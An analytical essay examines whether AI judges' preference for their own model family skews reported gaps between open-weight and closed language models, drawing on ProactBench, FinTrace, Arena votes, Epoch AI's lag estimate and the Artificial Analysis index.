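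Family preference explains much of this. Differences in strictness don't, because the judges' averages over all seven models are nearly the same (57.5, 57.4 and 58.4). GPT-5.5, Claude and Kimi each got their highest score from the judge in their own family, which scored them 7.5, 4.8 and 7.2 points above the average of the other two judges. If family had no effect on scores, all three matches would occur by chance about one time in 27. The open judge favoured itself about as much as the GPT judge favoured GPT-5.5.

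Harfi and colleagues report that the judges' disagreements split roughly evenly between stricter and more lenient verdicts, and they see no uniform bias against any company. But that count pools all seven models, so a judge that grades a model from its own family leniently and that model's rivals strictly can still show an even split.

Judges favoring their own model family can't explain all of the swing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Flash are unrelated to any of the judges, yet the two open models' average lead over Gemini was 4.1 points under GPT-5.4, 11.9 under Claude and 8.0 under Kimi. The GPT judge may favor closed models in general, or it may favor something specific to Gemini's answers. This comparison can't distinguish between the two because Gemini is the only closed model in it.

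### One type of task accounts for most of GPT-5.5's fall

ProactBench's hardest tasks come at the end of a conversation, when the user says the job is finished and the model still has to add something useful. In the paper's example, a user plans to load the car after work and drive to an event. A reply that wishes the user a safe drive fails, while a better one recommends packing the car in reverse order of installation, so the items needed first come out first.

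GPT-5.5 came first on these tasks under all three judges, and an open model came second each time:

| Judge | GPT-5.5 | Best open model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.9 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 27.5 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.7 | 28.7 | 5.0 |

The open model's score hardly changed, so the lead shrank almost entirely because GPT-5.5 lost 17 to 19 points when Claude or Kimi replaced the GPT judge. These tasks make up 31% of the full benchmark. If the 50 conversations have the same mix, these tasks account for nearly all of GPT-5.5's overall drop under Claude and about 60% of its drop under Kimi.

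Harfi and colleagues treat the smaller leads as the more cautious estimates, which seems right. But changing the judge doesn't show that GPT-5.4 was wrong, since it may have recognised useful additions that the other two judges missed.

### How much of the swing could be chance

Each score in the first table has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points, so the closed models' 4.3-point lead is compatible with no lead. The change in the lead between judges has a separate margin of error, because the judges graded the same answers. The Claude and Kimi judges agreed with GPT-5.4 on roughly 60% to 65% of verdicts. If most disagreements were by one step, such as partial instead of pass, the margin of error for the change in the three-against-three lead is about 4 to 5 points.

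By that rough estimate, the 7.7-point swing between the GPT and Kimi judges is unlikely to be due to chance, while the 4.5-point swing between GPT and Claude could be. The estimate treats every answer as independent, but several answers come from the same conversation, so the true margin of error is probably somewhat wider.

The sample sizes also differ, from 132 answers for Qwen3.5-9B to 167 for Gemini, because the team kept only answers that all three judges had scored. This makes comparisons between models less exact. It doesn't affect how each model's scores change from one judge to another, because all three scored the same answers.

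Changing the judge doesn't change which models wrote the test material, and those models can also influence the gap. GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria that all three judges applied, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the assistant's side of the conversations up to the point of each test. When the team had GPT-5.5 write that side instead, in 20 conversations, scores rose by an average of 8.7 points for five closed models and 6.3 for six open ones. With so few conversations, the 2.4-point difference could easily be chance.

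### Other swaps with open and closed candidates

ProactBench is one benchmark with an unusual subject, and most of the other judge swaps moved the gap less. In *FinTrace* (Cao, Li et al., 2026), 13 models carried out financial research with a set of 247 data tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored six aspects of the work, such as its logical order and the quality of the final answer, and a program calculated three more. Claude models took the top two places, so the researchers had the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro regrade everything.

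*Omni2Web* (2026) tests whether models can edit a web page after watching a narrated screen recording. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main judge, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro re-graded six models on 300 recordings. The table also includes *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared AI agents' descriptions with reference descriptions. All leads are in points out of 100.

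| Benchmark | Models compared | Closed lead under each judge |
|---|---|---|
| ProactBench | Three closed, three large open (averages) | GPT 4.3, Claude −0.2, Kimi −3.4 |
| FinTrace | Top three closed, top three open (averages) | Claude 12.6, DeepSeek 10.9 |
| Omni2Web | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K3 | Gemini 7.8, GPT 6.3, DeepSeek 5.9 |
| Circuits, parts of a model | Three closed (average), Qwen3-Coder-30B | GPT 28, Gemini 37 |
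| Circuits, overall task | Three closed (average), Qwen3-Coder-30B | GPT 53, Gemini 49 |

The closed models stayed ahead in every case except ProactBench, where their initial lead was smallest. In the circuit study, replacing the GPT judge with the Gemini judge widened the gap on one measure and narrowed it on the other, although the same agents had produced both sets of descriptions. So neither judge consistently widens or narrows the gap. Qwen came last on both measures under both judges, but it was a small model compared with three leading closed ones.

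In all three studies that used an open judge, that judge gave closed models their smallest lead. This would happen by chance about once in 18 times, and Omni2Web supports the pattern only weakly. The lead there is just 0.4 points smaller under the DeepSeek judge than under the GPT judge, and the pattern no longer holds if Gemini 3.5 Flash is replaced with the other strong closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.6 points ahead of Kimi K3 under the Gemini judge and 0.4 ahead under DeepSeek, but 0.2 behind under GPT-5.5, a judge from its own family.

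The FinTrace scores also suggest a cause other than favouritism. DeepSeek spread its marks less widely than the Claude judge, which brings strong and weak models closer together regardless of who made them. It lowered the two Claude models by about 2 points each, as one would expect if the Claude judge had favoured its own family, but it lowered the unrelated Gemini 3.1 Pro by just as much. It raised two weaker closed models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, by 2.1 and 2.4 points. The largest increases went to the two lowest-scoring models, Llama 3.3 70B (3.6) and Qwen3.5-9B (4.5).

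Swapping the judge couldn't test another possible source of bias in FinTrace, its reference solutions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three closed models that were also tested, wrote the candidate solutions. An AI judge chose the references from these candidates, and financial experts reviewed the results. The program compares each model's steps with the references, so an open model that reaches a good answer through different steps could lose points before any judge grades its work.

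A judge can also change one model's score substantially by interpreting a single criterion differently. In Omni2Web, Nvidia's small open model Nemotron 3 Nano was 35 points behind the leader under the Gemini judge and 20 behind under GPT-5.5. All three judges agreed that it had made almost none of the requested edits, but GPT-5.5 gave it 75 out of 100 for revisions, while Gemini gave it 9. That difference accounts for 13 of the 14 points it gained under GPT-5.5.

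### Why a stable ranking doesn't mean a stable gap

Many papers that test a second judge report only whether the ranking changed. In *ReFigBench* (2026), AI agents rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. GPT-5.4 graded all 10,000 results, and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B then re-graded them. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.988. But Qwen's average scores were 6 to 14 points higher, depending on the agent, so switching judges could change the gap between two agents by up to 8 points, about as much as the three-against-three lead changed in ProactBench.

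If a different judge shifted every model's score by the same amount, the gap would not change. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, two other judges were more lenient than the usual GPT-5.6 judge by a roughly constant amount, and their rankings correlated with the original at 0.92 and 0.94. In *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far models defer to users' beliefs, using Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge reversed no statistically significant difference between models, though some differences stopped being significant.

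The choice of candidates can also limit what swapping judges reveals. *DRIP-R* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Mistral model to grade customer service conversations, and reports no evidence that judges favoured their own company's models. But three of the four candidates (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS) came from OpenAI and the fourth was a Qwen model, so only the GPT-5.4 judge could have shown such a preference. On one of the scored qualities, agreement between judges fell to about 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

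### Does an answer key keep the gap stable?

If judges disagree mainly about taste, giving them the correct answer should keep the gap the same whichever judge grades. The largest test is *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. GPT-5.4 checked ten models' answers against an answer key, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then re-graded the answers from the nine models other than itself. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts.

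Agreement that high limits how far the gap can move. If each answer is graded either right or wrong and two judges disagree on 1% of a model's answers, their scores for that model can't differ by more than 1 point. The gap between two models therefore can't change by more than the sum of the judges' disagreement rates on those models. For both GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Llama 3.3, the judges disagreed on 0.32% of answers, so the gap could change by at most 0.64 points. It changed by 0.43 points.

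That is two thirds of the maximum, which suggests that the few disagreements were far from random. The judges disagreed on about 156 answers from each model. The published scores imply that the GPT judge was more favourable on about 131 of those answers for GPT-5.4 but only about 27 for Llama. The GPT judge also scored OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 0.20 points higher than the Claude judge did, and Gemma and Qwen almost 0.20 lower.

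So a family preference may exist even here, where it has almost no room to affect the grades. The judge also had to find each model's final answer before checking it, and on one true-or-false task, a mismatch in the expected format caused much of the disagreement. Some of the apparent preference may therefore reflect how models present their answers.

Other settings in the same audit affected scores far more than the choice of judge did. One benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break, which cut off the open-weight Qwen3.6 before it had finished reasoning. The model scored 0% instead of 86%. Another benchmark allowed only five tokens per answer, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% instead of 81%.

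Smaller studies also find high agreement when judges have an answer key:

- In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the open-weight judges Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b agreed on whether an attempted answer was correct in 98.2% of cases.
- In *PoTRE* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with a Google judge on 98% and 97% of 100 difficult exam questions. One disagreement arose because Claude didn't recognise a mathematically equivalent answer.
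- In *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), small Llama and Gemma judges had chance-corrected agreement of 0.91 to 0.96 on three sets of factual questions. It fell to 0.83 on a fourth set, where some questions have several valid answers but the key lists only one.
- In *TRAPSBench* (2026), agreement among three judges ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. It was lowest when they had to decide whether a reply to an unanswerable question counted as an answer.

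Judges agree less when the key leaves more to their judgment, and much less when there is no key. On the same scale, agreement between pairs of ProactBench judges was 0.35 to 0.46. Judges disagree partly because they apply different standards, not just because they are erratic. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which checks whether AI-written papers report their numbers accurately, had two judges grade some papers more than once. Each judge repeated its own verdict at least 93% of the time, but the two agreed with each other only 82% of the time.

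Low agreement between judges on single answers can change the gap but doesn't always, because the disagreements cancel out in the average unless they depend on which model wrote the answer. FinTrace's judges also had to assess quality, and closed models' lead changed by less than 2 points. Grading against an answer key is therefore good evidence that a gap doesn't depend on the judge, while a gap from open-ended grading needs to be checked with another judge.

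For some tasks, a program can do part of the grading. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents know when not to act. For tasks that involve changing something, such as cancelling a booking, a program checks whether the agent took the action and a GPT-5.4 judge reads its final message. The agent must pass both checks. A biased judge could still fail an agent unfairly, but it couldn't pass an agent that had taken the wrong action.

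### Juries of several judges

If every judge is biased towards certain models, one remedy is to use several judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposes a panel of smaller models from different families in place of one large judge.

Averaging the scores of ProactBench's three judges gives the closed models a lead of 0.3 points, with GPT-5.5 on 64.2 and Qwen3.5-397B on 63.8. But this result depends on which models are the judges. GPT, Claude and Kimi each have a judge from their own family that raises their average, while Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini don't.

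Another option is to exclude each judge's grades for models from its own family. The closed models then trail the open models by 0.3 points, so both methods give a tie. GPT-5.5 drops to 61.8, two points behind Qwen. With this method, different panels grade different models, so differences in the judges' strictness no longer cancel out. That matters little here only because the three judges were about equally strict.

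*AlienBench* (2026), which measures the originality of models' writing, tests for favouritism by removing the judge that shares a provider with a model and checking whether the model's rank falls. This can reveal strong favouritism, but a model with a comfortable lead could lose several points without losing its place. Measuring the effect on the open-closed gap would require the change in score.

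The circuit study used the lower of its two judges' scores for each answer, so neither judge alone could inflate the score of a model from its own family. But if either judge was unfairly harsh on Qwen, the low score would stand.

### Why agreement among judges proves less than it seems

Suppose three judges each make a mistake on 20% of answers. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single judge.

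Real judges fall somewhere in between. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a jury is worth, where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation between their errors:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are worth 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1 independent ones. Each added judge helps less, and no jury with that correlation can be worth more than 2.5 independent judges. Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which suggests that a jury of the strongest models may be worth less than its size implies.

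The formula covers errors that vary from answer to answer. Adding more judges to the vote doesn't reduce a preference they all share, such as one for the style of text that most of them were trained on.

We can't tell how large *r* is from agreement rates, because judges can agree on a wrong verdict. Someone has to check the verdicts. Berriche and colleagues' annotators checked 120 of the hardest cases in the cybersecurity audit, half of them answers where the GPT judge had found no clear final choice and half where it had disagreed with a simple text-matching program. The GPT judge was wrong on seven, or 5.8%. In the larger groups from which these cases came, the Claude judge had disagreed with the GPT judge on 5.4% and 1.9% of verdicts. At those rates, the two would disagree on only four or five cases in a sample like this. So the Claude judge probably shared at least two of the seven mistakes,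 although the numbers are too small to be sure.

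## Whether human raters see the same gap

Human raters don't belong to any model family. If they see about the same gap between open and closed models as AI judges do, the judges' model families can't explain most of that gap.

An AI judge's rate of agreement with human raters doesn't show which models gain when the two disagree, though evaluators often cite it to defend AI judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on more than 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

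### What an agreement rate can hide

Suppose people compare a closed model with an open one 1,000 times and prefer each of them 500 times. Two AI judges then grade the same answers:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the closed model where people picked the open one | 100 | 200 |
| Picks the open model where people picked the closed one | 100 | 0 |
| Agreement with people | 80% | 80% |
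| Closed model's win rate | 50% | 70% |
| Closed model's lead in Elo points | 0 | 147 |

The two judges agree with people equally often, but the second turns a tie into a large lead. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't reveal this problem, because Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is 0.6 for both judges. Kappa has the same form as Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge that often disagrees with people can still measure the gap accurately if its errors cancel out.

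*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest recent agreement study, tested 21 judges from nine companies. On MT-Bench's 2,391 human-labelled comparisons, the judges' raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged from only 0.376 to 0.511. Chance agreement, the team's explanation for the difference, can account for only part of it, because at the team's estimate of about a third, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figure also leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. A kappa of 0.5 means judge and human gave the same verdict on about two thirds of all comparisons, so many of the disagreements must be about whether two answers were equally good. These disagreements matter less for the gap, since a tie counts as half a win.

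The eight open-weight judges agreed with people about as well as the 13 closed ones did, with average kappas of 0.44 and 0.45. An evaluator therefore doesn't need a closed judge to get close to human preferences, at least on MT-Bench, where the answers come from early-2023 models.

The judges differed much more on JudgeBench, where answers are labelled by correctness instead of human preference. Kappa ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o from eighth to eighteenth. So a judge can share people's preferences without being good at spotting errors. Norman and colleagues had turned off reasoning in the reasoning models, which may have lowered some of these scores. They tested whether judges favoured the first answer or the longer one, but not whether judges favoured models from their own family.

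### When judges agree with each other more than with people

A judge swap can't reveal a preference that all AI judges share but people don't.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for such shared preferences. They used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people and five AI judges (GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B). The table shows the average correlation between two sets of scores:

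| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Made-up content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, judges agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but judges agreed with people much less. The difference was smaller for the task's requirements, which are easier to verify. On a second set of questions, about health, judges comparing two answers had a kappa of 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that agreement among judges isn't evidence that they agree with people.

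They also argue that adding more judges doesn't solve this, because the average moves towards what the judges share. Their own figures are more encouraging than that sounds. To compare a panel with a person fairly, they set one rater aside and used the average of the other two as the target. The team reports the results as angles, which convert into these approximate correlations with the target:

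| What they scored | One judge | Five judges, averaged | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Made-up content | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Five AI judges together came close to a single human rater on the first two qualities and did better on the third. This comparison favors the AI judges, because averaging several people's ratings would also remove some of their noise. Human labels can be very noisy, as they were in Awuni and colleagues' study.

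None of this shows that the judges' shared preferences help closed models. The team tested for family preference on the health questions, where two of the three models that wrote the answers, Sarvam-M and Qwen3, also served as judges. Judges from a model's own family rated its answers almost the same as the other judges did, within 0.035 standard deviations. But both families are open-weight, so the test didn't cover GPT judges grading GPT answers, where other studies found the strongest bias.

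### The gap in Arena's votes

People decide the results on Arena, without an AI judge. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used Arena's data to track how far the best closed model led the best open one. The last row of the table comes from a leaderboard Arena published around November 2026. The win rates assume the standard Elo formula.

| Time | Best open-weight model | Closed lead in points | Implied win rate for the closed model |
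|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51% |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3 | 39 | 56% |

The report presents the February 2025 figure as a comparison between the US and China, but it also compares a closed model (o1, the leading American model) with an open-weight one (DeepSeek-R1). Human raters therefore saw almost no gap on two occasions, and the gap widened again later in 2025. The November lead has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the small fall since March could be chance.

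Stanford HAI also gives the March gap as 3.4%. That percentage means little because Elo scores have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce it to 2.0%, even though the votes would be the same.

GDPval-AA, the test of office work that a panel of AI judges grades, gave a very different picture in 2026, when its closed lead fell from 246 points in early July to 10 in November. Comparing the same pairs of models on both leaderboards removes one source of difference, namely which models happen to be in first place:

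| Closed and open-weight model | Closed lead on GDPval-AA (AI judges) | Closed lead on Arena in November (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 92 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 10 | 22 |

The AI judges gave the closed model a much larger lead than human voters did in the first pair and a slightly smaller one in the second. The second difference is well within the margins of error. The first exceeds them, but it may have nothing to do with the judges. GDPval-AA tasks require finished pieces of professional work, while much of Arena's traffic is ordinary conversation, where strong models are harder to tell apart. Human votes therefore confirm that the best closed models are still ahead in chat, but they can't show how large the lead should be on a different kind of task.

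### Private testing and unequal data

Human votes are a fair check on AI judges only if the leaderboard treats open and closed models alike. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena didn't. They examined two million comparisons involving 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own open-weight models to Arena and suspected that the site was showing them too rarely.

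Their first complaint was that Arena let a few companies, mainly Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 versions are equally good, with a margin of error of 10 points on each score, the top-scoring one will appear about 10 points better than it is by luck. That error is larger than the gap between open and closed models in August 2024, but only a fifth of the gap in March 2026. If the versions differ, the company can also pick the one whose style voters like most, and new votes won't remove that advantage.

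The second complaint was that Arena's data was shared unevenly. By the team's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Showing a model more often gives its developer more examples of what voters ask and prefer, though it doesn't raise the model's score directly. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That gain equals about 200 Elo points, more than any gap in the table of Arena votes.

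Closed developers' real advantage is probably far smaller than the experiment's result, because the experiment compares a lot of Arena data with none, while both open and closed developers have some. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena, but an AI judge usually grades the answers, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how people would have voted.

The third complaint was that Arena had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, and that 64% of the retired models were open. Arena can score two models relative to each other even if they were never compared directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them. Retiring models breaks some of these chains, which makes the scores of older open models less reliable but doesn't clearly lower them.

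Arena's organisers replied that they tried to meet every developer's requests for testing, and that a developer who asked for fewer tests wasn't being treated unfairly. This answers the complaint about access better than the complaint about selection, because publishing only the best of many results inflates a score even when every developer may do it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a partial remedy from September 2025. If a company tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. The new votes remove the part of the inflation that came from luck.

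### The Llama 4 episode

Developers of closed models received most of the data, but the best-known case of selective testing involved an open-weight model. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena, which made open models appear to have nearly caught up with closed ones. Meta released the weights of a different version, which ranked far lower.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged the difference in a podcast interview that Willison (2025) quoted. He said Meta had tuned one version for the leaderboard, while the released version "has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down". Meta disputed accusations that it had gamed its benchmark results.

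On the Arena leaderboard of 22 November 2026, the released Maverick ranked 260th of 427 models. In the table from around that date, it had 1,327 points, compared with 1,398 for the older DeepSeek-R1 and 1,336 for Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B, which is also older. It would have been a mistake to count the human votes for the experimental version as evidence about a model that people could download, even if those votes were sincere.

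### How style moves the gap

Voters also respond to presentation, as Gudibande and colleagues' raters did when they judged imitations of ChatGPT. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced a correction for four features of an answer: its length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. With one feature, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a* − *k* × *d*))

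Here *d* is the amount of the feature in A's answer minus the amount in B's, and the software estimates *k* from the votes. If people tend to choose the longer answer even when comparing the same two models, *k* is positive and the formula attributes part of a wordy model's success to length. After the correction, Llama 3.1 405B rose to third place on hard prompts.

That result might suggest that style had made open models look weaker than they are. Comparing Arena's leaderboards with and without the correction tests this more broadly. The leaderboards date from different times, so their top scores aren't comparable, but many older models can be compared because they have the same or nearly the same votes on both.

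| Closed and open-weight model | Closed lead without the correction | Closed lead with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) and Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Llama 3.1 405B | −3 | 7 |
| o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | −7 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 38 | 23 |
| GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | −14 | 13 |

The correction narrows the closed lead in two pairs and widens it in three, so it doesn't systematically favour either side. Its effect depends on the two models' habits. Qwen3-235B gains 15 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro but loses 27 to GPT-5. In three of the pairs, the correction changes which model is ahead. The changes are modest in terms of votes. The 27-point swing moves GPT-5's implied win rate against Qwen from 48% to 52%.

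It isn't obvious which column is right. A longer answer may contain useful detail, so the correction may remove some real quality along with the padding. The correction also covers only four visible features, so a model can still gain from a confident or flattering tone.

AI judges may respond to length differently. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and a judge's verdict on MT-Bench, at most 0.011 for any of the 21 judges. Even a fair judge should show some correlation if better answers tend to be longer, so the low figure may partly reflect how the team measured the correlation. They warn against assuming that the result holds for other instructions or tasks.

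Human votes can also favour a model family. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary conversations into comparisons partway through, with two randomly chosen models answering the user's next message. Voters favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. People who choose to talk to Claude, for example, may already like how it writes, or a Claude model may continue another Claude model's conversation more smoothly. Arena estimated this advantage and removed it from the scores, much as it does with style.

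### People and AI judges on the same answers

The cleanest test has people and AI judges grade the same answers from open and closed models, and compares the gaps they find. Few studies do this, but those that come closest suggest that AI judges see a somewhat larger closed lead than people do. GPT-4 favoured ChatGPT over its imitators slightly more than Gudibande and colleagues' human raters did. Li and colleagues' AI judges wrongly favoured GPT-4 more often than they wrongly favoured open student models. Han and Kim's AI judges all scored Alibaba's systems lower than Arena's voters had.

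These results are weak evidence about today's gap. The first two concern models from 2023 that had learned from OpenAI's models, and Han and Kim's nine systems included only one open-weight model. A difference between human raters and an AI judge also doesn't necessarily mean the judge is biased. Raters who were swayed by the imitation models' confident tone overestimated what those models knew, so a judge that favoured ChatGPT more strongly was more accurate.

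Expert raters would be less easily impressed. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review when they published, but it could show whether doctors also rank the two Qwen models last.

Two datasets could provide further tests without new ratings. MT-Bench's human labels cover both open and closed models, and Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict from their 21 judges on the same comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues have released scores from three people and five judges for answers by 27 models. Both teams report how often judges and people agree, but not how the gap between open and closed models differs between the judges' ratings and the people's.

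## How far published gap figures depend on AI judges

Claims about how far open-weight models trail closed ones usually come from either Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in months or the scores in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. An AI judge can distort these figures only through the tests it grades. Epoch's estimate seems to be based almost entirely on tests with definite answers, while about a third of the Artificial Analysis index depends on open-ended grading.

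### Epoch AI's lag in months

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. For January to May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months, or 8 points (margin of error 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The index combines many benchmarks, and a plain average of their scores wouldn't work, because different models take different tests and 60% on a hard test can mean more than 90% on an easy one. Epoch instead fits a curve to each benchmark:

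expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a benchmark as the opponent, plus a slope for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Software finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. On Epoch's scale, GPT-5 has an ability of 150.

To turn abilities into a lag, Epoch takes the best open model available on each day and finds the most recent date when the best closed model wasn't clearly better. It refits the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and the open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, but it would still count as level with Gemini if it scored higher in one resample out of 20. If Epoch instead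 required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four, even with the same grades.

AI judges have much less influence. Epoch's database of benchmark results also supplied most of the data for a 2026 analysis of 17 well-known tests, and all 17 have definite answers:

| Grading | Tests |
|---|---|
| A program runs the model's work or checks the result | Terminal-Bench, Aider Polyglot, WeirdML, FrontierMath (two sets), METR's time horizons |
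| Multiple choice or a match with a known answer | GPQA Diamond, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, SimpleBench, MATH Level 5, GSM8K, a mock AIME maths exam, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI (two versions) |
| An AI judge compares the answer with a known one | Humanity's Last Exam |

Epoch's index may also include a few tests that need a judge to grade open-ended answers, but each would have little effect. Suppose a test's average score rises from 27% to 73% as ability rises by 20 points. Near the middle of that range, one point of ability adds about 2.5 points to the score, so a judge that added 7 points to closed models' scores would make them look 2.8 points more able on that test. If the test were one of 20 with equal influence, the 8-point gap on the index would change by about 0.14 points.

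### The Artificial Analysis index

Lambert calls the Artificial Analysis index the most popular benchmark for commenting on the gap. The index is a weighted average of test scores out of 100. The April scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and GLM-5.2's June score comes from its *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Artificial Analysis covered Kimi K3 in a July post (2026) and announced version 5 in October (2026). The last row uses the score on its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page and assumes that Kimi's score hasn't changed since October.

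| Date in 2026 | Index version | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4 | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro: 54 | 6 |
| 17 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | GLM-5.2: 51 | 9 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| October, old version | 4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 |
| 27 October, new version | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
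| November | 5.0 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 19 |

The gap quadrupled in October without any new model. Artificial Analysis dropped three tests from its index, including GDPval-AA, on which an AI panel rated Kimi K3.1 Pro almost level with the best closed model. It also added tests of coding and scientific work and replaced three others with harder or cleaner versions. An earlier revision, which shifted the index towards agent tasks, also changed scores (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K2.6 fell from 54 points in April to 43 in June. Raschka (2026), whose gallery of model designs lists the index scores, keeps the versions separate for this reason. A trend line through the table's last column would mix changes in the models with changes in the index.

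The latest gap is also uncertain. The 11 to 12 points that EconoTimes reported in December exactly match how far Kimi trailed October's two leaders, GPT-6 Astra (57) and Claude Opus 5.5 (58), so the report probably predates or omits the November releases. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had gained 5 points on its predecessor, which puts it at about 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60. Models from three rival companies were therefore at least 14 points ahead of Kimi's October score, which a judge's preference for one family can't explain.

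Analysts also convert the index into a gap in months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the developer yaroslavvb (2026) calculated how much earlier a closed model had reached each record-setting open model's score. The gap was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June and ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months for earlier open models. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for tracking change over time. According to its *AI Trends*, this index uses item response theory, the same family of methods as Epoch's curve. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level a closed American model had reached 93 days earlier.

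### Who grades the nine tests

The methodology page of Artificial Analysis names the judge for every test that has one:

| Test | Share of the index | What it covers | Grading | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific research tasks | Program | None |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Software and system tasks | Program | None |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research-level physics | Program | None |
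| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Office work in simulated apps | Program | None |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions | Reference answer | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Expert exam questions | Reference answer | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real software projects | Program tests plus an open-ended rubric | GPT-6 Luna |
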